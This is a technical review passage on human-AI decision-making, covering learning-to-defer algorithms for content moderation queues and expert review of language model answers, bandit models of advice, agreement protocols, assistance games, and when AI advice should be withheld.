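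Two tests used recorded human answers. In the first, 396 people each solved ten puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a knapsack of limited capacity. The "model", a simple algorithm that packed at most four items, scored about as well as people on average but did well on different puzzles. Without a budget limit, the mediator did better than either alone. Its regret grew roughly like T^(2/3) instead of √T, and was much higher when the budget covered only half or a quarter of the time. Reid and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes equally noisy results on all cases, whereas puzzles with harder arithmetic may produce noisier results.

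The second test used 28,997 classifications of distorted images by 145 people. The mediator did worst when it was paired with a standard image classifier and could use a quarter of the human time. People were often more accurate than this classifier, so the best strategy was to consult them as many times as possible. But people sometimes took far longer than usual, and the mediator couldn't predict when. A mediator with a budget in hours therefore needs to predict well both how long people will take and how accurate they will be.

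### When deferred cases have to wait

A mediator can stay within a yearly budget and still send forty cases in one morning to a doctor who can see only ten. Lykouris and Weng (2024) study this kind of queue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They cite 2023 figures for Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

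When a post arrives, the algorithm sees its type, such as text or video, and decides whether to keep or remove it for now and whether to add it to the review queue. At the end of each period, the algorithm chooses which waiting post the reviewers will work on. The reviewers always judge correctly and reverse the first decision if it was wrong. The algorithm gets labels only from reviewed posts.

A post matters for a lifetime of ℓ periods. Each period that a harmful post stays up or a harmless one stays down adds to the loss. Let r be the expected loss per period from the better of the two initial decisions. A post that nobody reviews has an expected loss of rℓ. If a review finishes after d periods, the expected loss is only rd, but a review that finishes after the post's lifetime saves nothing.

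Suppose one post arrives each period and the reviewers finish a review in half the periods. They can review at most half the posts. An AI-only policy reviews none, so it loses rℓ/2 more per period than a policy that reviews half would. A human-only policy admits every post, so the queue grows by one post every two periods. If posts last 500 periods, a post that arrives in period 500 has about 250 others ahead of it. Each takes two periods on average, so its review comes about 500 periods later, when it no longer matters. Posts that arrive after it are also reviewed too late, even though the reviewers are always busy.

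Lykouris and Weng prove that the human-only policy's regret in this example is at least rℓ/6 per period once the horizon is at least 21 lifetimes. Fixed admission thresholds don't avoid the problem, because in the worst case every post that arrives falls outside the range the policy admits, and the policy then does no better than the AI-only policy.

Their alternative, BACID ("balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay"), compares the loss a review could avoid with the delay that admitting the post would cause. It admits a post of type k if

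β · rₖ · ℓₖ ≥ Qₖ,

where Qₖ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant β is 1/√(K·ℓ_max), with K the number of types and ℓ_max the longest lifetime. With two types and lifetimes of 800 periods, β is 1/40. If r is 0.4 for one type, its right-hand limit is 8, so BACID admits another post as long as no more than eight are waiting. If r is 0.1 for the other type, the limit is two. Reviewers take the oldest post from the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed.

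A larger β makes the queues longer, so reviews come later. A smaller β can leave reviewers idle after BACID has turned away posts they could have checked. The chosen value balances these losses and gives an average regret on the order of √(K·ℓ_max) per period when arrivals and staffing are steady. In some settings, every deterministic policy with a fixed rule has an average regret of at least √ℓ_max/6, even when each type's typical harm is known. BACID's average regret therefore grows with the lifetime at the best possible rate.

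In a simulation, staffing dropped from nine reviewers to two for the last 1,000 of every 5,000 periods. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes of 50 to 500 periods. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse. One of them knew the arrival rates and staffing levels at all times but could not respond when chance made the queue longer than expected.

### Why optimism alone fails

BACID takes as input how harmful each type of post tends to be. When this is unknown, the usual approach is to start with a deliberately high estimate of the benefit of a review and lower it as labels arrive. Lykouris and Weng show that this approach can leave one type of post unreviewed forever.

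In their simulation, text posts last 10,000 periods and half are harmful. Videos last 1,000 periods and 95% are harmful. With two types, β is about 0.007. The policy admits texts until at least 35 are waiting. Even at the highest possible loss for videos, 1 per period, it never lets more than eight videos wait. Reviews of both types take equally long, so the reviewers always pick from the longer queue, which is the one for texts. The policy reviewed no videos in 100,000 periods. Its estimate of their average harm stayed at zero, and it kept every video on the platform.

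A policy with full information might also leave the videos unreviewed, but it would remove them. Optimism raises only the estimated benefit of reviewing the current video. It does not account for what that video's label would reveal about thousands of later ones.

OLBACID ("optimistic and label-driven BACID") therefore adds a second queue for posts whose labels the algorithm needs. A post enters this queue if, given the data so far, its type could still be either clearly harmful or clearly harmless on average. Reviewers always take posts from this queue first, but it holds only one at a time, so it can't use up all their time. In the simulation, OLBACID soon learned that videos were mostly harmful.

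Learning adds a term on the order of K·ℓ_max/√T to the bound on average regret, and terms that shrink like 1/T but can be large when T is small. Learning's advantage over optimism alone depends on how long the videos last. If they last only briefly, wrong decisions about them do little harm. If they last nearly as long as texts, their queue grows long enough for the optimistic policy to review them anyway.

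Both algorithms work poorly when there are many types. If a thousand types have one post each in the queue, each type's queue looks almost empty even though a thousand posts are waiting. COLBACID, the contextual version, groups types that take about equally long to review and measures congestion by group. It also estimates harm from features shared across types, so a label for one type improves the estimates for others. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of types, but in the worst case the part of the bound that remains after learning grows like ℓ_max^(2/3) instead of √ℓ_max. For a lifetime of 10,000 periods, that is 464 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

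The queue also delays learning. Most theory of delayed feedback assumes that the learner's choices don't affect the delay, but here each admission delays later labels. BACID's limits on the queues help control this delay. COLBACID reviews the posts in each group in order of arrival, so when a new post arrives, only a limited number of earlier posts from its group can still lack labels.

### An accuracy threshold that moves with the queue

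*To Defer or Not to Defer?* applies similar ideas to a language model whose answers experts can review. Each answer comes with a confidence level. One way to get it is to have the model answer the question 20 times and count how many answers agree. The mediator doesn't know how accurate the answers are at each confidence level. It either sends the answer to the user or puts the question in a queue for the experts, who are always right. It incurs one penalty for each wrong answer it sends, another for each review, and a third for every round each question waits in the queue.

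Adding a question to the queue also raises the expected cost of later rounds. The marginal cost of deferral, M, is the review fee plus this increase, and it never falls as the queue gets longer. If an answer is right with probability h and an error costs c_e, accepting it has an expected cost of c_e(1 − h). The best policy therefore defers exactly when

h < 1 − M/c_e.

Suppose an error costs 1. If the marginal cost of deferring is 0.15, the mediator should defer answers that are less than 85% likely to be right. If a long queue raises that cost to 0.40, the mediator should defer only answers that are less than 60% likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would go to an expert when the queue is short and straight to the user when it is long.

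The threshold can fall quickly. In the paper's main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The experts finish one question per round with probability 0.35. These are the thresholds in the last round:

| Questions already waiting | Expected wait for a new question | Marginal cost | Defer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 rounds | 0.31 | 69% |
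| 3 | 10.4 rounds | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 21.9 rounds | 0.91 | 9% |

The threshold never exceeds 69%, so with these costs the best policy lets through any answer that is at least 70% likely to be right, even when the experts are idle.

### Learning the accuracy of each confidence level

The mediator gets a label only when an expert finishes a review, so it needs a safety margin, as in the earlier derivation for selective feedback. The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, uses a pessimistic estimate. It starts by treating every level's accuracy as zero. After n reviews at a level, with a share ĥ of the answers right, it uses the lowest accuracy q for which

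n · kl(ĥ, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T.

The function kl(ĥ, q) = ĥ ln(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) ln((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly an accuracy of q fits the observed share ĥ. Using it gives a narrower margin than Hoeffding's inequality when nearly all answers are right. With this estimate and no queue, the mediator in the earlier derivation could stop asking after 33 correct answers instead of 103.

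KL-PBD recalculates the marginal cost in every round as if the pessimistic accuracies were the true ones. If the model seems less accurate, the predicted need for the experts in later rounds rises, so the marginal cost of using their time now may be set too high. The mediator can therefore accept some answers that it should defer, as well as defer some that it should accept. The proof shows that these extra mistakes don't change the overall growth of regret. The delay in receiving labels also adds little regret, because the queue's maximum length limits how many labels can be outstanding.

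With K confidence levels, regret over T rounds is at most on the order of (K log T)/γ, where γ is the smallest nonzero gap between any level's accuracy and any threshold the best policy might use. Because there is a threshold for every queue length and round, this gap could be tiny. A second bound doesn't depend on γ and grows like √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

Lower bounds show that both rates are close to the best possible. An algorithm that does well on every set of accuracies must have at least logarithmic regret on some of them, and its regret must rise as the gaps shrink. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on √(KT) by more than logarithmic factors. But the constants are large. With 21 equally common levels, 100,000 questions and the experimental costs, the second upper bound allows regret equivalent to about 23,000 additional wrong answers.

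### Results with language models

The experiments used answers from two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, to questions from three datasets: GSM8K (mathematical word problems), NuminaMath (more mathematics problems) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). The correct answers in the datasets stood in for the experts. Each of the 100 runs had 100,000 rounds, with one randomly chosen question per round.

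On the two mathematics datasets, more agreement among the 20 answers usually meant higher accuracy. A mediator that treated the share of matching answers as the probability of being right, and never learned, was competitive with KL-PBD. On MedMCQA, agreement was nearly uninformative unless all 20 answers matched. Even then, the answer was right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. The same mediator had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of KL-PBD.

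KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six combinations of dataset and model. In the best case, its regret was a quarter of KL-PBD's. KL-PBD's margin for error was therefore wider than these tests required. A greedy version that used the observed accuracy without any margin sometimes stopped collecting labels too early, as the theory predicts.

When reviews took time, KL-PBD and KL-PBD+, which account for the queue, generally had far lower regret than algorithms that ignored it. This advantage disappeared when experts finished every review before the next round.

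Accuracy sometimes fell as agreement rose, so the best policy could accept an answer at one level of agreement and defer one at a higher level. A rule that sends the least confident answers to experts would not account for these drops in accuracy.

### Why the regret figures aren't comparable

KL-PBD's comparison policy is given the accuracy at each level but has the same queue, waiting penalties and review speed as the mediator. A mediator given those accuracies could match it exactly, so regret measures only the performance lost by having to learn them.

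Lykouris and Weng use a much more demanding comparison, called a fluid benchmark. It divides review capacity among types of post using average arrival and review rates, and it counts every admitted post as reviewed immediately. Regret therefore includes losses from waiting in the queue as well as losses from learning. For a post lifetime of 10,000 periods, their lower bound on regret is about 17 per period in some settings, or 1.7 million over 100,000 periods, even for a policy with nothing left to learn. Under KL-PBD's comparison, a policy with nothing left to learn would have zero regret.

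When arrivals or staffing vary, a fluid benchmark also has to specify when review time can be used. Suppose all posts arrive early and expire before reviewers start work. A benchmark that can use any reviewer for any post would have zero loss, although no real policy could have reviewed a single post in time. Requiring each post to be reviewed in the period it arrives would be too strict, because waiting briefly can be useful. Lykouris and Weng therefore let the benchmark share review time only within windows of limited length, and their regret bound rises with the window length.

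The two models also suit different workplaces. BACID allows arrival rates and staffing to change over time and can choose which post to review next. KL-PBD assumes that arrivals and staffing follow fixed distributions, and it does not control the order of reviews. It also penalizes waiting equally for every question, whereas in BACID's moderation model the loss from waiting depends on the type of post.

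Both assume that experts are always right. If an error costs 1, the marginal cost is 0.15 and experts are wrong 10% of the time, the mediator should defer only when the model's accuracy is below 75%, rather than 85%. The experts' errors would also distort the labels. If they err independently of the model, a level with 80% accuracy would appear to be only 72% to 74% accurate. KL-PBD would then keep deferring answers at that level, although accepting them would cost less and leave the experts' time for other questions.

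## What can be guaranteed when the person makes the final decision?

The junior doctor in the Alzheimer's clinic can refuse an override, so the mediator's results also depend on what the junior does with its advice. Some researchers make strong assumptions about how people respond to advice, while others assume almost nothing and accept a weaker guarantee.

### Learning how to advise

*A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) treats advice as a game between a machine and a person who share the same goal. In each round, the machine receives some information about a case, such as a patient's record, and sends the person a message. The message can be a recommended action, a risk score or a highlighted image, or the machine can send nothing if the system allows it to withhold advice. The person combines the message with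 private information, such as how the patient behaved during the examination, and takes one of K actions. Both players then observe the action and its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Cases are drawn independently, so an action never affects the next case, whereas in a course of treatment it might.

The machine has N₁ advice policies, which are rules for turning its information into a message. The person has N₂ decision rules for turning the message and the private information into an action. Regret is how much less reward the players earn than the best pair of advice policy and decision rule would have earned.

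If the players share all their information and know each other's rules, they can keep expected regret over T cases to at most

√(2TK ln(N₁N₂)).

With 10,000 advice policies, 10,000 cases, two actions and one human rule, this is about 607. But people usually have private information, and there is usually some opacity, meaning that neither player knows the other's rules. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that either one is enough to raise the worst-case regret to at least

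c·√(T·N₁),

where c is a constant, even if the person never changes their rule. In the example, this is 10,000 before the constant, which is also the most that anyone can lose over 10,000 cases.

The bounds differ because the machine learns more from each case when nothing is hidden from it. It can then work out what the person would have done under every advice policy, so from one reward it learns about all the policies that lead to the same action. If the person's reaction depends on something hidden, the machine learns only about the policy it used. When there are as many policies as cases, it can try each policy only once on average.

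The proof uses an extreme example in which one of the two actions is always right. Even if the machine is given the right action, it has 10,000 possible messages to choose from, and the person's private information determines which of them will lead to that action in each case. The machine has to find the message that works most often, and can test only one at a time.

Real people are probably more predictable than that. The result also depends on having so many messages. If the machine can only recommend one of the two actions, and the person's rule stays the same, a standard algorithm keeps regret to at most 607 even with private information. A machine may therefore need far more cases to learn to use highlighted images well than to learn which action to recommend, although good images might help the person more.

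### When the person is learning too

Bordt and von Luxburg note that doctors who receive cardiac arrest alerts have reported learning over time how to interpret them. If the doctor and the machine both experiment, neither can easily tell whose change improved the results. They could try every combination of their rules, but regret would then be on the order of √(T·N₁·N₂).

The P2-EXP4 algorithm avoids much of this by letting the person choose the machine's policy. The person keeps a weight for every combination of advice policy and decision rule, and each round has four steps:

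1. The person picks an advice policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and tells the machine to use it.
2. The machine sends the message that this policy prescribes.
3. The person's decision rules vote on the action, using their weights in combination with that policy. The person picks an action at random in proportion to the votes.
4. If the reward is below 1, the person lowers the weight of every rule that voted for the action, again only in combination with that policy. The reduction is larger if the action was unlikely.

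One result therefore updates many of the person's rules at once, but only one of the machine's policies. The regret is at most √(2TKN₁ ln(N₁N₂)), so the number of human rules, N₂, appears only inside the logarithm. With 10 advice policies, 1,000 human rules, two actions and 10,000 cases, the bound is about 1,900. Trying all 10,000 combinations of policy and rule would give a bound of at least 10,000.

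No doctor could do these calculations during a shift. Bordt and von Luxburg acknowledge that their results describe perfectly rational players and that real people will generally do no better. They also point out that developers already do something similar when they train a few candidate models on past data and test which works best with doctors.

Learning is much easier if the best advice policy doesn't depend on the person's rule. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two alarms, and these are the shares of correct decisions:

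| | Doctor treats after every alarm | Doctor examines the patient first |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive alarm | 70% | 90% |
| Quiet alarm | 80% | 75% |

The sensitive alarm is 10 points worse with the first doctor and 15 points better with the second. Bordt and von Luxburg's condition, policy space independence, requires these two differences to be equal for every pair of advice policies and every pair of human rules. The players can then learn separately, with regret of at most

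√(8T · max(K, R) · ln(max(N₁, N₂))),

where R is the number of possible messages.

Ordinary deferral satisfies the condition because it treats the person as fixed, which leaves only one human rule. It needs only K + 1 messages, one for each action and one for "defer". In the example with 10,000 policies and 10,000 cases, the bound is about 1,490. But deferral achieves this partly by letting the model decide instead of the person whenever the model answers.

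The condition also holds if a fixed rule divides the cases between person and machine, even if both are learning. It may fail if the system is also learning how to divide the cases. Bordt and von Luxburg conjecture that learning is also hard when a machine gives yes-or-no recommendations to a person who is learning when to override them. Such recommendations are common in lending and university admissions, where people often review them.

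### Learning when to trust the advice

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly a person can learn to use a fixed AI system. The person makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient. Before seeing any advice, they have a confidence h that the patient is ill. The AI system then reports its own confidence b. The person has to learn the best decision for each combination of h and b, and finds out after every case whether the patient was ill.

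In the worst case, regret is at least on the order of √(|H|·|B|·T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels and T is the number of cases. With five human levels, 100 AI levels and 10,000 cases, this is about 2,240, ignoring constant factors. The person might learn nothing about one combination of levels from experience with another, so they in effect have 500 separate problems to solve.

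The problem is easier if the two kinds of confidence are aligned. Perfect alignment means that

P(ill | h, b) ≤ P(ill | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

In words, if both the person and the AI system are at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, illness must be at least as common in that group. An AI system can be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and still not meet this condition. Suppose the doctor has low confidence about half the patients at each AI level and high confidence about the rest, and these are the true chances of illness:

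| | AI confidence 60% | AI confidence 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence low | 55% | 45% |
| Doctor's confidence high | 65% | 95% |

The columns average 60% and 70%, so the AI system is calibrated. But if treatment is right whenever illness is more likely than not, a doctor with low confidence should treat when the AI's confidence is 60% but not when it is 70%. A doctor who sensibly trusts higher numbers more would get this wrong.

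Perfect alignment rules out such reversals, so the person needs only one threshold for each level of their own confidence. They should treat when the AI system's confidence is above that threshold. If missing an illness is four times as bad as treating needlessly, the threshold is where the chance of illness passes 20%. In the earlier example, the person has to learn five thresholds instead of 500 separate decisions.

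Thresholds are also quick to learn, because each patient's outcome shows how every possible threshold for that level of human confidence would have done. The algorithm uses whichever threshold has the best record so far. Its regret is at most on the order of √(|H|·T·log T), or about 680 in the example, regardless of how many levels the AI system uses. If |H| is small enough compared with (log T)² and the possible AI levels can be put in a list, a second theorem lowers this bound to √(T log T), or about 300.

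These rates omit constants, and the benefit of alignment depends on how finely the AI system reports its confidence. With ten AI confidence levels instead of 100, the lower bound without alignment falls from about 2,240 to 710, which is hardly more than the 680 with alignment.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the idea on data from two studies of people who had AI assistance. In one, 703 participants predicted the outcome of a card game. In the other, 471 participants made 15,063 predictions while dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities or guessing from census data whether someone earned over $50,000. None of the data were perfectly aligned, but three algorithms that learned thresholds had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately in all four groups of the card game and in three of the four other tasks.

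The algorithms' guarantees don't need perfect alignment, but they do require that, at every level of human confidence, the chance of a "yes" never falls as the AI system's confidence rises. The data mostly came close to meeting this condition, except in the census task, where the chance of a high income did not rise steadily with the AI system's confidence. Developers can use past data to check whether the condition holds, and can adjust an AI system's confidence to improve alignment.

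In these tests, the program replayed the records in random order and made the decisions itself. The results therefore show how fast an algorithm could learn from people's stated confidence, but not that people learn faster from aligned advice. The theory also assumes that the correct answer is known after every case, but a doctor who doesn't treat a patient often can't find out whether treatment would have helped. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave that case open.

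### Limiting harm without a model of the person

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, assume nothing about how the person thinks, learns or reacts. In each round of a conversation, the person sends a message and a set of possible answers, and the AI system replies with its own message and set. The person decides when to stop. The correct answer is revealed afterwards, and the system adjusts before the next case.

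The method limits two kinds of error. Counterfactual harm occurs when the person's set contains the correct answer and the AI system's set leaves it out, which may lead the person to drop it. A complementarity failure occurs when both sets miss the correct answer. Users can define these more precisely, for example by counting harm only if the person included the correct answer twice in a row. The experiments counted harm in any round but complementarity failures only in the last.

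The AI system gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus its estimated probability. With the definitions from the experiments, it includes answers from the person's set if their score is at most τ, and other answers if their score is at most λ. After case t, it updates the two thresholds:

τₜ₊₁ = max(0, τₜ + η(Hₜ − ε))

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η(Fₜ − δ))

Here Hₜ is 1 if counterfactual harm occurred and 0 if not, Fₜ is defined the same way for a complementarity failure, ε and δ are the target rates, and η is the step size.

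Suppose the junior doctor proposes "normal" or "mild impairment", and the AI system assigns probabilities of 0.15 to normal, 0.55 to mild impairment and 0.30 to risk of dementia. The scores are then 0.85, 0.45 and 0.70. If τ is 0.80 and λ is 0.75, the AI system's set contains mild impairment and risk of dementia, but not normal. If the patient is normal, excluding the doctor's correct proposal is counterfactual harm. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, τ then rises by 0.095 to 0.895, so the system would keep "normal" in the next case like this one. Each case without harm lowers τ by 0.005.

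If both thresholds start at zero, then after any number of cases T, whatever the person does,

share of cases with harm ≤ ε + (1 + η)/(ηT),

and the same holds for complementarity failures with δ in place of ε. The proof is short. Once τ reaches 1, the system includes every answer the person proposes, so no harm can occur and τ can't rise further. It therefore never exceeds 1 + η. Each harm adds η(1 − ε) to τ and each harmless case subtracts at most ηε, so too many harms would push τ past that limit. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, the bound is 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000.

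This theorem only limits how often the AI system's sets leave out the right answer. It doesn't compare the system with a good policy, as a regret bound would. Listing every possible answer would satisfy both limits without helping anyone. The system could also meet the target exactly without using any judgement about which answers to keep. If the step size is 20 and the person's set always contains the correct answer, the system could reject everything on one case, accept everything the person proposes on the next 19, and repeat. The rate of harm would then be exactly 5%.

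The theorem also counts harm as a share of all cases, not just those in which the person had the correct answer. If the person had it in only 20% of cases, a 5% limit lets the AI system leave out the correct answer in a quarter of those cases. The limits apply to the AI system's sets, not to the person's final decision.

Noorani and colleagues tested how the sets affect decisions by recruiting 50 people for 1,000 rounds of counting shapes in cluttered images. Participants saw each image for one second and guessed a range of three numbers. An AI assistant that saw a noisy version of the image then suggested its own set, and participants could revise their range. With one version of the assistant, participants whose first range contained the correct number dropped that number 5.1% of the time if the assistant's set included it, and 35.3% if the assistant caused counterfactual harm by leaving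 it out. With another version, participants who had missed the correct number found it 35.8% of the time if the assistant's set included it, and 6.4% if it didn't.

These differences may overstate the assistant's influence, because it probably made more errors on difficult images, where people were also less sure. Comparing versions with different targets is a fairer test, because participants were assigned to one at random. People abandoned correct answers more often with the version that had a looser limit on harm, and recovered from errors more often with the version that had a stricter limit on complementarity failures. This supports a causal effect, though each version had only about 17 participants. Even when the assistant included the number they had missed, most participants didn't find it.

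### Exchanging predictions until both agree

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesian reasoners who start with the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions must agree. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these reasoners with a person and a model that take turns stating a probability until their probabilities differ by less than ε. The outcome is then revealed to both.

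The protocol requires both sides to be conversation-calibrated. For example, across the many cases where the model predicts a 40% chance of illness and the doctor then predicts 60%, 60% of the patients must turn out to be ill. This is much weaker than requiring ideal reasoning, because each side's predictions only have to be right on average for each combination of its own prediction and the other side's last one. An algorithm can make any model conversation-calibrated, at least approximately, whoever is on the other side.

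If both sides meet the condition over enough cases, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the cases. This is because a calibrated reply that differs from the previous prediction by at least ε lowers the average squared error by at least ε². If more than a fraction δ of conversations are still going, the average squared error over all cases falls by more than δε² per round. Squared error starts at no more than 1, so this can't last more than 1/(ε²δ) rounds. For the same reason, the final predictions are more accurate than either side's first ones.

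The bound is 1,000 rounds per patient for the two sides to agree within ten percentage points on 90% of cases. In another version, they exchange only recommended actions and agree once each considers the other's choice nearly as good as their own. The bound is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds with the same tolerances. Real conversations might be much shorter than these worst cases. But the theorem holds only if the person is conversation-calibrated, which no algorithm can ensure.

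A person and an algorithm can also agree quickly without combining what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each party sees the result of a different coin toss and both must predict whether the two results match. Each says 50%, so they agree at once, although they could have known the answer by sharing what they saw.

They show that information does combine under two conditions. The first, weak learning, requires that whenever some rule using both parties' information beats a constant guess, a rule using only one party's information also beats it, if only slightly. The coin example doesn't meet this condition, but suitably bounded linear rules do. The second strengthens conversation calibration by requiring a party to do at least as well as the best rule using only its own information, for each combination of its own prediction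 and the other's last one. Under both conditions, the final predictions have sublinear regret compared with the best rule using both parties' information. The first condition is necessary for this kind of argument, because whenever it doesn't hold, some predictions have no regret against either party's own rules but do worse than the best joint rule.

Agents that exchange only their preferred actions can fail to reach the best decision. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* in which two agents must combine three pieces of information to choose between two actions. If the agents exchange probabilities, each message passes on one more piece, and they reach the best decision. If they exchange only their preferred actions, every message repeats the action that the first piece suggested, and their final choice differs from the best one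 in a quarter of cases.

In the main test, pairs of language models solved mazes, with each model given only half the map. For three of the four models, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move. Correcting the probabilities with an algorithm that used labelled mazes at least doubled average success rates after four rounds. Part of the gain arose because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For one model, a rule that just replaced predictions of "up" and "left" did about as well. No people took part, but the result suggests that the probabilities a language model states may need correcting before a person relies on them.

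Agreement can take much longer when agents have limited computing power and must first find a shared set of starting beliefs. For this setting, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a time bound that grows exponentially with the size of the task and the number of agents. All these protocols assume that the participants communicate in good faith. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) drops this assumption and has a user consult several models, each with different wrong goals. Under certain conditions, competition between the models gives the user the benefits of a perfectly aligned one.

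### When only the person knows the goal

In an assistance game, the person's goal is hidden from the machine. A doctor might want a cautious plan for one patient and an aggressive plan for the next. An assistant that books the follow-up appointments can observe only which test the doctor orders. The doctor acts first and the assistant responds, so the person has authority over the goal but doesn't make the last move.

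*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to play repeated assistance games. The person and the assistant receive the same reward. The person can work out what every combination of actions would have earned, while the assistant sees only the reward they got. The person's goals may change from case to case, but they are all fixed in advance, so they can't depend on what the assistant does.

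Finding the best pair of strategies is computationally hard, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward. If the best pair would earn 9,000 over 10,000 cases, the target is about 5,690. The shortfall from the best pair's full reward can therefore still grow in proportion to T. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage with sublinear regret, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

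Against this lower target, regret grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The person's algorithm simulates a planner who chooses strategies for both players and changes them only about √T times. After each change, the assistant must infer the new plan from the rewards. Standard methods for following a target that changes p times have regret of about √(pT), which gives T^(3/4) when p is √T. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the person can signal each change through a sequence of actions, and regret falls to about √T.

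The T^(3/4) bound also grows with the number of available actions. If the person and the algorithm each have five actions, the bound exceeds the number of cases until there are about 390,000 cases, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee also requires the person to follow the algorithm. In the √T version, the person must sometimes choose an action to send a signal rather than to help with the current case, which a doctor could hardly do when ordering tests.

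The assistant in this model has no private information, but a diagnostic system usually does, because it was trained on far more records than any doctor could read. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what can be guaranteed when the person and the assistant each have information the other lacks.

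## When should advice be withheld, and can that be learned for each person?

Advice that is usually right can still make a person's decisions worse. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 20 of 100 patients and an AI system misdiagnoses 15, including three whom the doctor also misdiagnoses. The system could correct 17 of the doctor's errors and introduce 12 new ones. If the doctor accepts the correct advice in 6 of those 17 cases and the wrong advice in 8 of the 12, the doctor's errors rise from 20 to 22.

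Giacchetta and colleagues replayed people's recorded judgements of whether emails were fraudulent. Accuracy was about 79% when people never saw a model's prediction and 76% when they saw one for every email. A policy that chose when to show the prediction, for at most 30% of emails, reached about 81%. Showing predictions for the emails that a classifier found most uncertain never did better than showing none, because advice doesn't necessarily help on a hard case. On a task with noisy images, by contrast, showing support every time raised accuracy from 77% to 85%.

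Advice can also make people less cautious. In experiments from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received advice were less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them override the advice more often, but they still said "I don't know" less than people without advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) describes another possible harm, so far only in theory. Advice that arrives before people have gathered their own information can change how much they gather and make their decisions worse.

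### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. After one flag, the chance of illness is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83%. But if the system reads the same X-ray as the doctor and always flags the same patients, its flag adds no information and the chance remains 6.5%. A doctor who neglects the correlation would believe it was 83%.

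In their main model, a person estimates a number from several equally informative pieces of evidence, and the loss is the squared error. The AI system reports the average of the pieces it has. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the amounts of information in the person's prior knowledge, the person's evidence and the system's evidence. Let λ be the share of the system's evidence that the person already has. The expected losses are

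person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

person with advice: 1/S + 2λτ_A/S², where S = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The term containing λ is the penalty for overlap. If at most half of the system's evidence overlaps with the person's, advice always helps. If more than half does, advice helps only when

τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H).

When τ_A is below this threshold, it is better to withhold the advice, even though it contains new information.

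Suppose a doctor has ten pieces of evidence and prior knowledge worth two more. The system has five pieces, four of which the doctor also has. If an estimate from a single piece has an expected squared error of 100, the doctor's error without advice is 100/12, or 8.33. With advice, the doctor counts the four shared pieces twice, and the error rises to 8.65. An ideal reasoner would use the same advice to reduce the error from 8.33 to 8.13.

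The threshold in this example is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 pieces, so advice from a system with five pieces is too weak to show. If the system had ten pieces, eight of them shared, its advice would reduce the doctor's error to 7.85. If it had more than about 11 pieces, with the same share of overlap, it would do better alone than the doctor would with its advice.

This is a mathematical result, and Amin and colleagues don't measure overlap in any real clinic. They also assume that the person knows exactly how reliable each source is and is mistaken only about the overlap. As alternatives to withholding advice, they suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, or designing displays that separate new information from what the person already has.

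### Advising only when the gain exceeds the cost

A system that decides case by case whether to advise must estimate how likely the person is to accept advice that contradicts them. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, estimate this probability for each person. The person first chooses between two answers, and the system then either recommends the other answer or gives no advice. Each contradiction carries a penalty α for the time the person spends resolving it.

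Let q be the probability that the system's answer is right and p the probability that the person accepts it. If an error costs 1, the expected loss is q without advice and p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + α with it. The system should therefore advise only when

p(2q − 1) > α.

Suppose ten contradictions are as bad as one error, so α is 0.1, and the system is 80% likely to be right. If a doctor accepts such advice 30% of the time, the expected gain is 0.18, which is above α, so the system should give the advice. If another doctor accepts it only 15% of the time, the gain is 0.09, which is below α, so the system should withhold it.

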